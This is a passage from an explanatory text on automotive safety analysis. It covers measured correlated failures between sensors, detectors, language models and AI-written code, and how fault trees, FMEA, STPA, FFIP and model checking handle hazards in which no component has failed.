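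The network can also separate a cause's direct and indirect effects. Dense traffic makes a miss more likely directly, through the second sensor, and indirectly, by hiding objects from the first. The direct route alone accounts for 82 per cent of the effect and the indirect route alone for 2 per cent. The rest occurs only when both act together. The second sensor is therefore the best place to start reducing the effect of traffic.

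All these numbers are illustrative, and Gansch and colleagues leave validation with real data to future work. The comparison shows that the two methods can rank causes differently, but not which ranking would be better for a real car.

*Systematic Modeling Approach for Environmental Perception Limitations in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and Liggesmeyer, 2021) uses real measurements. Two experts chose the network's arrows between factors such as weather, road condition, reflection and occlusion, and a program learned the probabilities from about 20,000 lidar records, mostly from motorways near Stuttgart. The researchers built a separate network for each of 140 areas around the car, each measuring 20 by 10 metres. The average is about 143 records per area, which is very few for estimating the effects of rare weather. They studied only lidar, so the results don't show how often different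 kinds of sensor miss the same object.

### How often learned components err together

To measure dependence, researchers have to test both components on the same objects. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran one detector that used only camera images and another that used only lidar on 187,544 labelled objects from real driving. The last column of this table multiplies the two miss rates that follow from their results:

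| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars at all distances | 42.6% | 28.3% | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| All objects, 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| All objects, 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| All objects, 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| All objects, over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |

The two detectors missed the same car almost twice as often as independence would predict. Distance is a common factor, since both have trouble with faraway objects. But even within each distance band, double misses are more frequent than independence would predict, so adding distance to the model would not remove all of the dependence. Some of the remaining dependence probably comes from the objects themselves. For instance, both detectors missed 82 per cent of distant pedestrians who returned few lidar points.

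The miss rates are high because they include distant and partly hidden objects, and because a detection in the wrong place counts as a miss. The rates for a person standing directly in front of the car would be different. Cao and colleagues did not study weather. Double misses could exceed the rate expected under independence by a much larger factor when misses are rare. Beyond 50 metres, misses are so common that this factor could be at most 1.3, even if the camera missed everything the lidar missed.

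Two networks that process the same camera image have even more in common. In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested seven detectors in a driving simulator and compared all 21 pairs, counting both missed objects and false detections as errors. Two versions of the YOLO detector, which have similar architectures, erred together on 14.5 per cent of objects. Given their combined error rates, this figure would be at most 3.6 per cent if their errors were independent. For the best pair, FCOS and SSD, the figures were 7.1 per cent and at most 3.9 per cent.

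Different architectures did not guarantee different errors. SSD and a version of YOLO had the largest overlap of any pair, at 15.8 per cent. Using more networks still helped, since a single network erred on 19.4 per cent of objects but five networks all erred on only 4.4 per cent. Running one network on images from five cameras was less effective, with shared errors on 9.7 per cent, although the side cameras could not always see the relevant objects.

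Language models also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, so replacing two models with better ones may make their errors less independent.

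A majority vote can't correct an error that most of the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was correct on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Some pairs of models share errors far more often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined four pairs. Among the cases where at least one model in a pair was wrong, the share in which both gave the same wrong answer ranged from 2.1 to 46.5 per cent. Designers therefore need to test the pair they intend to use.

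Redundancy can still help when failures are dependent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used AI coding agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same program. The agents wrote 48 versions that passed the entry test. In a million test cases, at least two versions failed together in 429, compared with about 115 expected under independence. Many versions contained the same geometrical mistake. Even so, combining three versions by majority vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

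*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) divides the improvement that voting achieves by the improvement expected if failures were independent. A similar calculation for the fog example gives about 90 per cent, since the second channel reduces misses from 10 in 1,000 to 1.1, whereas independence would reduce them to 0.1. The second channel is worth having, but the remaining risk is still eleven times what the fault tree predicts.

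### Hazards without a failed component

A car can also crash when every component meets its specification. Suppose the specification requires the learned detector to report obstacles from a distance of 50 metres. The radar processing unit has to ignore stationary objects, so that the car doesn't brake for bridges and road signs. The car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs

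30² / (2 × 8) ≈ 56 metres

to stop. The detector reports the lorry at 50 metres and the controller brakes immediately, but the car still hits the lorry at 10 m/s (36 km/h).

No minimal cut set represents this crash, because none of the basic events in the braking model has occurred. In a fault tree made only of AND and OR gates, the top event is false whenever all the basic events are false. If an analyst made the top event true in that case, the minimal cut set would be the empty set. Additional failures can't prevent the top event in such a tree, so the tree would predict a crash in every situation. An FMEA can't represent the crash either, since each row starts with a failure mode. The derivation can therefore be complete even though the analysis omits an important hazard.

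Werling and colleagues describe a similar gap in ISO 26262. If nobody has specified that an automated car must slow down for potholes, driving into one too fast doesn't count as a malfunction. Engineers who follow the standard therefore won't derive a safety requirement for potholes.

Engineers could respond by adding the interaction to the fault tree by hand. For the lorry, they could add the set {stationary obstacle, speed above 28 m/s}, because above that speed the car can't stop within 50 metres. If both conditions hold in 1 per cent of encounters, this set contributes about five times as much risk as all the sets in the original model combined, where every event had a probability of 10⁻³.

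This method can represent any interaction that engineers can describe, but it does not discover new ones. Gansch and colleagues note that ISO 21448 recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which can help engineers find them. It has engineers ask when a control action would be unsafe, including when it comes too late, without first assuming a broken part. Engineers also have to keep the added events up to date. If a new detector has a range of 80 metres, the critical speed rises to about 36 m/s, but the tool will continue to use 28 m/s until they update the event.

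Functional Failure Identification and Propagation (FFIP) uses simulation to look for such effects early in a design. Shefa and Topcu describe four steps:

1. Engineers assign each function to the components that perform it and map the flows of energy, material and signals between them.
2. They describe how each component behaves in its normal and faulty states, often using coarse values such as "zero", "low" and "high".
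3. They write rules that classify each function as healthy, degraded, lost or without flow.
4. A program simulates fault scenarios and applies the rules.

FFIP can find combinations of component behaviour that degrade a function, and newer versions can also trace effects between parts that have no designed connection. In Shefa and Topcu's example, one electrical substation shuts down and its load shifts to others that were meant to operate independently, overloading them. The basic method does not calculate probabilities or rank the results by severity.

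For the stationary lorry, FFIP could classify the function "stop before the obstacle" as lost even though every component is in its normal state. But the engineers would have to simulate a scenario without faults and write a rule that compares the stopping distance with the detection range. Coarse values might still hide the problem, because the car can stop in time from 25 m/s but not from 30 m/s, and both speeds might count as "high".

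Shefa and Topcu conclude that FFIP suits interconnected systems better than FMEA does and depends less on expert judgement. They base this on a review of the literature, not on a trial in which engineers used both methods. The claim about expert judgement is doubtful, because engineers still choose the states, rules and scenarios that FFIP uses.

Behaviour models allow a more thorough search. If the model includes speed, distance and detection range, a model checker can look for a collision without injecting any faults. It can find combinations of normal behaviour that lead to a collision and that nobody listed, or prove that the model contains none. The emergency-braking model would need substantial changes first, because its obstacle reports contain no distances, it ends at the brake command, and its top event is a missing command instead of a collision. Even then, the proof would cover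 only the conditions in the model. If the engineers modelled only a dry road, a proof that the car always stops in time from 25 m/s would not rule out hitting the lorry on ice.
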